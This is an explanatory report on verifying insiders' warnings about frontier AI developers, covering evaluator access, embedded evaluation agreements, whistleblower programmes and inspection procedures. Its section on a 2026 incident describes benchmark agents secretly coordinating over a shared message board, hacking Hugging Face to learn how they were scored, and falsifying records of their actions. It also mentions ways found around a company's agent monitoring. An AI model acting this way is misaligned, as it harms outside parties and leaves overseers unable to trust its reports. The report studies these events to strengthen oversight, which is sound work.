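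Training records would provide much better evidence. A model that starts from random numbers predicts text very badly at first and improves quickly, while one that starts from Qwen's weights predicts text well almost immediately. Huawei's log of the first hour of training could therefore settle the question, if the company kept it and an inspector could confirm that it was genuine. The public had complete white-box access to Pangu, but the decisive evidence about how Huawei made it was still inside the company.

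### Protecting secrets and security

Companies have a serious objection to deep access. Nobody can take back a model's weights once a thief has copied them, and each additional person with access to the weights gives spies another target. An evaluator who also works for a competitor could learn a training method worth billions of dollars without copying anything.

Outside evaluators also need to keep secrets, because a company that sees their test questions could train its model to pass them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that access arrangements need to protect both sides. This is particularly important after a warning, because the questions might reveal what the insider said and therefore who the insider is.

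The simplest protection is to require evaluators to work at the company, on its computers and under its security rules, and to take out only their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest restricting the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, who read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already share secrets on controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers, and frontier developers have started to do so too. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that agreements OpenAI signed in November 2026 let outside assessors use checkpoints, source code and training data.

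An evaluator can also publish a conclusion without the material behind it. Apollo Research recommends this as a way for developers to gain credibility while keeping sensitive information private. The drawback is that the public has to trust the evaluator, though this is probably better than having to trust the company about itself. Brundage and colleagues would reduce this drawback by letting the board and, in some cases, regulators read the full report while the public gets a redacted version.

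Remote testing is harder to secure because the evaluator connects from another building. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine how attackers might exploit such a connection and what could protect both the evaluator and the company's data. In a basic secure environment, the evaluator can run approved programs on a locked-down server but can't copy files from it. Companies can build this with ordinary security tools, and it protects the weights well, but the evaluator has to trust the company that the server holds the right model.

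Confidential computing could remove some of that dependence. The chip keeps its data encrypted while it works, so even the server's owner cannot read the evaluator's test questions. It also produces a signed record of the software that is running, which the evaluator can check. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that some versions of these features are already common in AI chips. They add that using them to verify what a company does with its models still involves unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, such as chip suppliers that one side does not trust.

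Cryptographic commitments can reveal later changes to evidence, and they take little computation. A standard program turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing even one number in the file changes the hash, and it is practically impossible to make a different file with the same hash. A developer could give a regulator the hash of each checkpoint on the day it saves the file, without revealing anything useful about the weights. If an insider later warned about the March checkpoint, an inspector who arrived in June could hash the file the developer provided and check that it matched the hash from March. The same method would work for logs and test reports.

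The mathematics of hashing is decades old, and every large company already uses it for other purposes. But a hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since the hash was calculated. A company could falsify a log beforehand, or leave a checkpoint off the list. It is much harder to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, or that a declared training run really produced the weights. Researchers have proposed methods, including rerunning parts of the training, but Baker and colleagues say that many verification technologies still have to be built or tested against determined attackers.

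They set a demanding standard because they have in mind governments that would cheat on a treaty. A domestic inspector can put engineers under oath and fine a company for destroying files, so a visit, a locked-down server and a list of hashes may be enough. Many investigations would not involve the weights. For example, dated test reports can show whether a company rushed its safety tests, and they would teach a spy very little about how to build a model.

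## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

Starting in July 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic let small teams of outsiders work in their offices and examine unpublished records. Each company set the terms, and those terms largely determined which questions the outsiders could answer.

### The Hugging Face investigation

On 29 July 2026, less than three weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days in OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data.

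Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, trace the attack to a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on it and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

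Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as intended because of mistakes in the benchmark. They worked together on other ways to get a passing score, and the investigators concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents acknowledged in their chains of thought that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Some agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though all the cases the investigators found were small experiments.

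These findings support Jacob Coxon's claim that the agents had acted of their own accord. Each agent's instructions limited it to one specified weakness in its target, so no person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But many of the agents were responding to requests from other agents, and one OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases.

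#### What the investigators could read

OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but could not run the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data.

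The investigators therefore needed to know whether anything was missing. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the break-in. After they noted this limitation in a draft, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. The investigators then chose 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

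An inspector following up an insider's warning could use the same check and would have a good chance of catching a company that left out inconvenient logs. But the check works only when two sets of records overlap, and in this case OpenAI had supplied both.

Three people could not read all this in six days. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, and someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need almost four working weeks to read one of three million tokens. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident they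 would have noticed.

#### What they could not establish

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, nearly all about what happened between 26 June and 13 July. The questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes worked. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, which would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months.

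Nine days after the three outside evaluators published their findings, Reuters was the first to report on the German wiki and the alleged resistance inside OpenAI to a wider inquiry. Most of the agents' activity on the wiki came before the period OpenAI had set for the evaluators' review, and the review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation. If an OpenAI employee had told them about a cover-up, the evaluators would have had no agreed way to investigate it.

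OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published account, except a description of the inquiry's scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. In a footnote, they add that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction choices, though they stand by their conclusions. Any evaluator who depends on invitations will probably feel the same pressure.

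### The agreements of October and November 2026

The companies usually kept tight control over what evaluators published. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had a researcher inside OpenAI testing how it monitors its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report on this pilot, while the public got only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators were not allowed to disclose what OpenAI had redacted. In mid-October, Stan (2026) wrote in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets.

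Evaluators wanted to see how companies develop and monitor their models, as well as the right to publish. In September Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It added that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. For example, an evaluator who sees only the finished model can't check whether a company's monitors cover everything its agents do.

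Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees were working in its offices with company laptops and access close to that of its own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's post as saying that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. In the lowest, organisations such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval before publishing.

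OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that builds tools for examining models' internals. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's part, and Mowshowitz reproduces much of what OpenAI and Apollo published about the terms.

| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo Research | OpenAI with METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
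|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | First phase of a longer programme |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone could detect it | METR: one large training run and, provisionally, monitoring. Transluce: OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire: models' internals during training |
| Access | Tools and systems close to those of in-house risk assessors | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | METR: checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run. Transluce: pre-approved models and documents. Goodfire: "deep access" |
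| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds as infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property | METR and Transluce: whatever falls outside the agreed scope |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share as they would with a colleague | Authorised staff only; formal conversations go on record | Transluce: pre-approved researchers only |
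| Publication | No veto; redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, which METR may dispute publicly | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, and Apollo may explain the effect on its conclusions | Goodfire: will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR can see most things at Anthropic apart from a short list of exceptions, while Apollo can see only what its agreement with OpenAI includes. If an insider reported something that nobody had thought of when the agreement was written, METR could probably start looking into it straight away, but Apollo might first have to ask for a wider scope. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and particular periods, although OpenAI has promised not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

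One of Anthropic's exceptions, for details of a model's architecture, could still block an important inquiry. If an insider warned that a new architecture was hiding a model's reasoning, as experts feared with GPT-6 Astra, METR would need those details. Anthropic usually withholds them, worried that evaluators who also work for other companies could leak them, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But it says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. To limit leaks further, the six evaluators may not share what they see even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

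#### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

In September Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", and many researchers thought the November agreements fell well short of that. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, the nonprofit that helped uncover the wiki incident, said that none of the four organisations could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Slack may be where employees first tell each other that something is wrong. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

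Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were disagreeing publicly. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the work as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, who directs research at OpenAI, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. Chen said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, its transcripts and monitors, and OpenAI staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused.

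Both accounts could be accurate, because OpenAI's largest training run is only one run. Apollo is meant to assess four things: whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. One training run could reveal a lot about the first question but very little about how models have behaved while OpenAI's staff were using them. Nightingale predicts that Apollo will probably have to report an inconclusive result. OpenAI could not fairly present such a report as evidence that its models are safe.

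### The attestation rule

Apollo may publish information from its discussions with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests that the information is true or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

An engineer might want to tell Apollo that managers ignored monitoring alerts during a training run. Apollo must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation with anyone who is not on OpenAI's list of approved staff, and a formal interview with someone on the list goes on record. An insider who needs to stay anonymous would struggle to use either route. Staff have another reason to be careful because OpenAI earlier dismissed Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's contact with METR.

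If the engineer talks anyway, Apollo cannot publish the allegation as an employee's unconfirmed claim. It can ask OpenAI to attest to the allegation, but that gives OpenAI a say in whether the public hears it. Or it can look for the alerts in the monitoring records and find out what managers did next. If the records support the allegation, Apollo can report the finding without relying on anyone's word. But the run may fall outside the agreed scope, or OpenAI may have grounds to withhold the records.

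The right to report a refusal is less useful than it seems, because OpenAI should refuse to attest to false claims but may also refuse to attest to true ones that embarrass it. If a company confirmed no false claims and only one in ten true but damaging ones, a refusal would make a claim slightly less likely to be true, so readers would be wrong to treat it as a confession. An attestation to a damaging claim is much more informative, because it goes against the company's interest.

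There is a good case for some restriction on quoting staff. Employees can be mistaken about their own company, and a remark over lunch may be a guess or a joke. Once a respected evaluator publishes it, readers will tend to trust it more than they should. Staff may also speak more freely if they know their remarks won't appear in public, and the rule makes evaluators less likely to publish a trade secret accidentally. Verifying a claim requires independent evidence anyway. OpenAI says it also has a process for giving evaluators official statements about what they learn informally.

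A less restrictive rule could meet most of these concerns. When METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its own risks in 2025, it drew on interviews with key employees and tried to indicate where its conclusions depended on non-public evidence. The Hugging Face investigators published one researcher's remark that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate, and added that investigating it was out of scope. Readers learned of a possible cause and could see how little support it had. OpenAI could have redacted the remark but didn't. Under Apollo's rule, the remark could not have appeared unless OpenAI attested to it or Apollo found other evidence.

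Anthropic's listed exceptions do not include employees' remarks, so METR could presumably publish a labelled remark from an Anthropic employee. In a proposal published the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A private interview protects a source better than a recorded one, though a company might still guess who talked.

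Apollo's rule weakens a warning least when it is detailed enough to check in the records, and most when it concerns what a manager said in a meeting that nobody minuted. Apollo could interview all the employees who remember the meeting, but it is unclear whether matching accounts from staff would count as independent confirmation.

### Objections to embedded evaluation

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks, he says, get teams of resident examiners and decades of established process. He expects six people to spend most of their time just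 keeping up with the documents.

Krell is probably right about a general audit. Three people spent six days on one incident at OpenAI, with a lot of help from AI, and never got to its causes in training. But checking a specific warning is a smaller job than a full audit, and six people could read the test reports for one model in a few days. Evaluation groups can also grow. In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Hiring people who can do this work may be harder than paying them, because frontier developers want to hire them too.

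A more fundamental problem is that the companies choose their evaluators and agree to each inspection. OpenAI can even approve individual members of some evaluation teams, according to Mother Jones. Voluntary access can, however, be faster than a subpoena. The Hugging Face investigators were reading raw chains of thought within three weeks of the attack, while California's attorney general was still complaining about OpenAI's answers seven weeks after serving his subpoena. An evaluator the company trusts may also hear things that staff would not tell a prosecutor. But a company with something serious to hide is the least likely to invite evaluators in, so a system based on consent will tend to miss the worst cases.

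#### Payment and independence

METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation. It did accept free credits for OpenAI's models, but it used them to analyse OpenAI's data, so they were more like the desk and computer a company lends its auditor than a fee. Goodfire's work at OpenAI may be excellent research, but the public shouldn't treat it as an audit. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

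Anthropic says its evaluators must have no stake in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally. This rules out the most obvious conflicts, but an organisation that exists to study frontier models still depends on developers for access. The footnote to the Hugging Face investigation shows that this can influence how evaluators write. Financial auditors face a similar temptation because their clients pay them. The law deals with this partly by requiring audits, so a company that dislikes one auditor has to hire another. A frontier developer that falls out with its evaluator can often stop using outside evaluators altogether.

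#### Withdrawn access and ignored findings

Companies can narrow or end an evaluator's access, and the main deterrent is publicity. So Apollo insists on what it calls meta-transparency, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Being able to speak during an assessment proved useful in the December dispute, because outsiders learned of the problem months before Apollo's reports were due. But Chen said he was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence the company's decisions while talks were still open, and an evaluator with fewer alternatives might have kept quiet.

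Evaluators cannot order a company to fix anything either. After the summer pilot found several ways around OpenAI's monitoring, the company said it had repaired the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. Auditors normally lack this power too. A financial auditor can refuse to approve a company's accounts but cannot fine it, and investors and regulators decide what to do next. An AI evaluator's findings can be useful in the same way if an official with the power to act on them reads them. Companies could also give evaluators the right to return and test each repair, which would cost little and would show whether it worked.

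### Pledges and laws on outside audits

Most of the evaluator agreements rest on promises. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, namely Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. They agreed to arrange independent assessments of their safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its November agreements support this commitment. The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that falsely claimed to have honoured it might face a complaint about deceptive claims, but that would punish the false statement without producing an audit.

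Two California bills, in their 2025 versions, sought to build up a profession of AI auditors, but neither would have forced a frontier developer to admit one. SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI systems, with developers free to decide whether to apply. An early version of the bill offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits as an incentive. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and let the public report an auditor's misconduct.

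Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of frontier developers starting in 2028, so companies will no longer be able to avoid them by not inviting auditors. An insider who is worried now still faces a long wait, and developers may replace their models several times before the first audit.

The federal FRONTIER Act was still a bill in November 2026. If Congress passed it as introduced, its limits on state rules could weaken or displace the Illinois requirement before that requirement took effect. Representative Lori Trahan's rewrite of the bill, which would preserve stricter state laws, might leave the requirement in place.

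#### Whether an auditor can take up a whistleblower's claim

As announced, the Accord gives insiders no channel to the auditors. AB 1405's reporting system would have helped an employee who saw an auditor ignore evidence, but not one who saw a developer skip a safety test. A mandatory audit under the Illinois law or a federal law would give auditors a firmer position, but a scheduled audit normally follows a fixed set of questions. Unless the rules require the auditor to follow up on tips, an insider's claim might be examined only if it concerned one of those questions.

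How far an auditor can pursue a claim depends mostly on its contract with the company. METR's terms at Anthropic seem broad enough for it to pursue most of what an employee might report. Apollo could pursue a claim at OpenAI if the claim concerned one of the four agreed subjects and a model within scope.

Even when an outside evaluator is free to hear an insider's warning, the law may not protect the insider for giving it. California's SB 53, for example, does not cover reports to outside evaluators. The EU Whistleblower Directive, by contrast, lets a company appoint an outside party to run its internal reporting channel. If a company appointed an evaluator, a worker covered by the directive could report to the evaluator with legal protection.

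Evaluators who report a suspected violation of law to the authorities have some protection, because the US trade-secret immunity is not limited to employees. But the immunity would not stop the company from ending their access.

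## How a warning could lead to an inspection

An employee's report about a frontier developer does not automatically lead to an inspection in either the United States or Europe. Some older industries do link reports to inspections. Nuclear regulators routinely follow up workers' warnings, and in 2015 a complaint about the blood-testing company Theranos led federal inspectors into its laboratory. But repeated warnings about the financier Bernard Madoff did not lead the regulator to uncover his fraud, although it had all the legal power it needed.

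### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* counts 95 reactors in the inspection programme, with thousands of inspection hours for each, equivalent to at least about a year of full-time work by one person. When a warning arrives, the NRC therefore already has staff who can enter the plant and know how it works.

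The NRC (2017) encourages workers to go to their own managers first, but anyone may report directly to the agency. According to the Organization of Agreement States, an association of state radiation regulators, an allegation doesn't have to describe a possible violation. An allegation coordinator contacts the worker to check the details, and the NRC normally sends an acknowledgement within 30 days. A review board can then order an inspection or investigation, refer the matter to another agency, ask the company to look into it, or do nothing. If the danger is urgent, staff must act at once. The worker eventually gets a letter explaining what the NRC did and whether it confirmed the concern.

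The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* counts 261 allegations in 2024 and 268 in 2023. Most contain one to three concerns. Over five years the agency confirmed about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about other users of radioactive material, such as fuel factories and hospitals.

The 78% figure does not mean that those reactor concerns were false. One anonymous worker at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois said that staff were afraid to raise concerns, but the report was too vague for the NRC to evaluate. Some workers withdraw their complaints before the agency reaches a conclusion. The figures also cover more than whistleblowing, because companies use the same programme to report suspected misconduct by their own staff.

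Interviews at the St. Lucie nuclear plant in Florida show that inspectors can miss a problem if they talk to only some departments. In 2024 the NRC received 21 allegations about the plant, up from four the year before. Inspectors first interviewed 12 people in engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, and found that they felt free to raise concerns. A separate team interviewed about 75 people in operations and found that most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern to their managers.

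The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* lists only three allegations about St. Lucie in 2025 and two in the first half of 2026. A falling count could mean that the problem is fixed or that workers have given up reporting it. Inspectors returned in March 2025, spoke to 29 people and found no new problems, which is some evidence that it was fixed.

The nuclear programme shows the value of access more clearly than that of any other condition for checking a warning. The NRC doesn't need to negotiate entry to a plant each time someone complains.

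### Theranos

Theranos claimed it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. Erika Cheung, who worked in its California laboratory, saw its devices repeatedly fail quality checks. She raised this inside the company, resigned in 2014, and wrote to the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) in September 2015. CMS inspectors examined the laboratory that autumn. In January 2016, CMS told Theranos in a letter that some of its practices posed "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety". CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate that July.

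This case shows what legal power adds to expertise. The reporter John Carreyrou recounts in *Bad Blood* (2018) that the pharmacy chain Walgreens, which planned to offer Theranos's tests in its shops, hired a laboratory consultant to assess the company. The consultant had the expertise, but Theranos would not let him see the laboratory. CMS inspectors could insist on entry, because a laboratory that refuses them can lose its right to test patients.

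Carreyrou also describes a routine inspection in 2013, when staff did not show a state inspector the room that held the company's own devices. The federal inspectors knew what to look for because of Cheung's complaint. But she made it more than a year after she left, and patients received unreliable results in the meantime.

### Madoff

Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones while pretending to trade. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst whose employer wanted to match Madoff's returns, concluded that the returns were impossible. He first wrote to the SEC in 2000, and his 2005 submission listed about 30 warning signs. One was that Madoff's claimed strategy would have required more options, a kind of financial contract, than existed in the whole market. Anyone could check that from public figures without trusting Markopolos or Madoff.

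The SEC could demand Madoff's records, question him under oath and ask other institutions about his trades. It carried out several examinations and investigations, but the fraud continued until he confessed in December 2008. The following year, the SEC's inspector general reported that the staff were inexperienced and had too readily accepted Madoff's explanations. Examiners drafted a letter asking an outside body for trading data but never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review. According to the inspector general, a simple inquiry to a third party could have exposed the fraud.

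The staff lacked the necessary expertise and persistence. They asked the suspect for proof and accepted what he gave them. An inspector at a frontier developer could easily make the same mistake by accepting the company's summary of a test without opening the raw results.

Markopolos had never worked for Madoff, and SEC staff gave that as a reason to doubt him. But his argument did not depend on inside knowledge. An office that receives warnings about AI would do better to ask whether it can check a claim than whether the claim came from an insider.

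### How AI differs

An NRC inspector can compare a plant with its licence, and a laboratory inspector can compare a test's error rate with an accepted limit. Frontier AI has no accepted limit on how often a model may deceive its testers, and no agreed set of tests it must pass before a company's own staff use it. An AI inspector can establish that a company skipped a test, but may have no standard for judging whether that was dangerous, and can often only compare what the company did with what it promised.

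Evidence about AI systems also changes faster than evidence in these older industries. In 2002 the NRC set a goal of closing 70% of ordinary technical allegations within 150 days and all within 360. A faulty pump will probably still be in the plant after 150 days, but by then an AI developer may have replaced the model, deleted the logs and moved the staff to other work.

There are also far fewer inspectors. The European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and the American testing centre CAISI have some capable staff, but none has a resident inspector at every frontier developer. The closest equivalent is the evaluators who now work inside some companies with those companies' consent.

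### Getting insiders to report

A warning can lead to an inspection only if someone sends it. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what led people to report wrongdoing in other industries. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries.

Of the 30 whistleblowers, 17 (57%) suffered retaliation. Up to three more may have, which would raise the share to 67%, but information about them is missing. Reporting harmed the careers of 43–57%. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their reports. Half first reported inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it.

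Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an office that would receive and investigate warnings about AI:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty. The SEC pays 10–30%, and AI insiders may need more because they risk unusually lucrative careers.
2. Set penalties high enough that breaking the law doesn't pay.
3. Ban retaliation, and ideally enforce the ban without waiting for a complaint.
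4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
5. Accept anonymous reports, through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Secure the office's own computers against anyone trying to identify its sources.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process reports.
8. Publicise it, possibly through mandatory training at AI companies.
9. Build trust in it, for example through public endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
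10. Advise people who are unsure whether what they have seen is a violation.

The advice service would address the uncertainty that AI insiders reported in AIWI's survey. Beri and Baker base their case for rewards more on economic theory, experiments and the SEC's record than on the 30 cases, because only four of those whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. They warn that AI companies could cite a very generous whistleblower programme as a reason to resist audits, and suggest that introducing such programmes gradually may work better.

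The study's main weakness is that it includes only people whose warnings succeeded. Even if 80% of them had kept copies of documents, that would not show that copies help, because unsuccessful whistleblowers might have kept them just as often. The sample also favours famous cases. Only 13% of these whistleblowers sought anonymity, but that figure could be too low, because people who stay anonymous are less likely to become famous. The retaliation rate could be too high, because a dismissal makes a case more newsworthy.

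Beri and Baker say they study how to attract reports, not how to process them. Processing may be harder. They cite an SEC figure of about 24,980 tips, complaints and referrals in the 2024 financial year and an estimate that 30–50 employees sift them, which works out to roughly two to four new reports per employee every working day. An AI office that followed every recommendation on rewards and publicity but neglected the seventh would collect thousands of warnings that it could not check.

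### Confidential contact with inspectors

Companies can often see who contacts a regulator, especially if the employee uses a company laptop or phone. Baker and colleagues, writing about treaties between governments, suggest making such contact routine. A company would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the length of a visit would not reveal who had something to report.

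Each employee could read the company's formal statements about their own work and say whether they were true. This helps when an employee does not know that anything is wrong. An engineer might not know that the company told the regulator it had tested a particular model, but would recognise the statement as false on reading it. To protect trade secrets, both sides would agree in advance on the questions that inspectors may ask.

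The interviews would take a manageable amount of time for a large company. If 300 employees each spent 20 minutes with an inspector every three months, each round would take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks for one inspector. The method would fail if a company shared a secret with only a few loyal people. Baker and colleagues add that AI could weaken the method over time, because companies that automate their research will have fewer human witnesses.

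### A procedure in seven steps

These cases and proposals suggest a procedure that a public office could follow.

At intake, the office records who saw what, when, and which model, checkpoint or document would prove it. It asks what the insider saw directly and how many other people know. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Allegation Program* says the agency prefers a name and telephone number because it may need more information. An anonymous two-way channel would allow follow-up questions without requiring a name.

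The office sorts claims by kind. It sends claims about events to people who can read logs, claims about a company's practices to people who can read its records, and claims about a model to testers. It can't inspect a forecast, but it can pick out any factual claims the forecast rests on.

Triage also determines how many inspectors the office needs. Suppose it receives 200 warnings a year, and an inspection takes two people two weeks. Inspecting every case would take 800 weeks of work a year, the work of about 17 full-time inspectors. If triage settled three-quarters of the cases without a visit, four or five inspectors could handle the rest.

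The office must order the company to keep the relevant logs, checkpoints, test results and messages before it asks any question that would reveal the subject of the warning. This is the least burdensome step, and it does little harm if the warning is false.

Inspectors ask for the least access that could settle the claim, and ask for more only if the answer is unclear. Baker and colleagues describe a similar escalation for ambiguous findings, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks, and a temporary shutdown only in extreme cases.

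The company sees the provisional finding and the evidence for it, without anything that identifies the source, and can reply to correct mistakes. Where they can, inspectors check the reply against a third party's records, which the SEC failed to do with Madoff.

The office issues a finding that the claim is confirmed, refuted or unresolved, and gives its reasons. An unresolved case should not count as clearance. The office also tells the insider the result. Ideally, the insider can comment before the case closes, because they may be the only one who notices that inspectors have checked the wrong thing. The watchdog group POGO criticised the NRC's draft guidance for involving the worker mainly at the beginning and end of an investigation.

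The office has to protect the insider throughout the procedure. It limits who knows the insider's name, removes identifying details from its requests, and watches for retaliation after the case closes.

### One disclosure from start to finish

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco maintains the software that lets her company's staff use its newest model. On 16 March the company gives the model to 2,000 employees. Its safety checklist lists the model as having passed a test of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. The engineer opens the linked report and sees that the test used a checkpoint from January, and nobody has repeated it on the March version.

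Her case is invented, but it resembles the 2025 allegation in AIWI's collection that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of its models rather than the ones it released.

Under the seven-step procedure, the office would class this as a claim about practice. It would order the company to preserve the March checkpoint, the checklist and all records of the test. An inspector would then ask for the test records of every model the company had put into internal use in the past year. The inspector would compare the checkpoint named in each report with the one staff received, which might take an afternoon if the engineer was right.

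The company might reply that the March version differed so little from the January one that it didn't need a new test. That could be reasonable, but the test records can't show whether it is true, so the inspector would need someone to run the test on the March checkpoint. The checklist entry would be false whatever the result, but a bad result would also reveal an urgent danger.

Present law could stop her disclosure at several points.

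| Step | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The attorney general can receive it, but SB 53 may not protect an engineer outside the safety team | The AI Office's tool can receive it, but she may struggle to enforce EU protection in California |
| Triage | A clear violation only if the company had promised this test before internal use | The company may argue that the AI Act does not cover a model still in-house |
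| Preservation | SB 53 gives no express power to freeze a checkpoint | Signatories to the code of practice must keep documentation, which may not include the checkpoint |
| Inspection | A subpoena can obtain records and testimony, but a right to run the model is uncertain | The AI Office can demand documents and test the model, if the act applies |
| Finding | A court can impose up to $1 million per violation | The Commission can impose a much larger fine, if the act applies |

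In California, the second obstacle is the most serious. SB 53 requires the largest developers to explain how they review their risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, but it lets them choose the tests. If this company's published framework promised a biological test only before public release, skipping that test in March might not have broken any rule. The false checklist would matter legally only if the company had relied on it in a statement to the public or the state.

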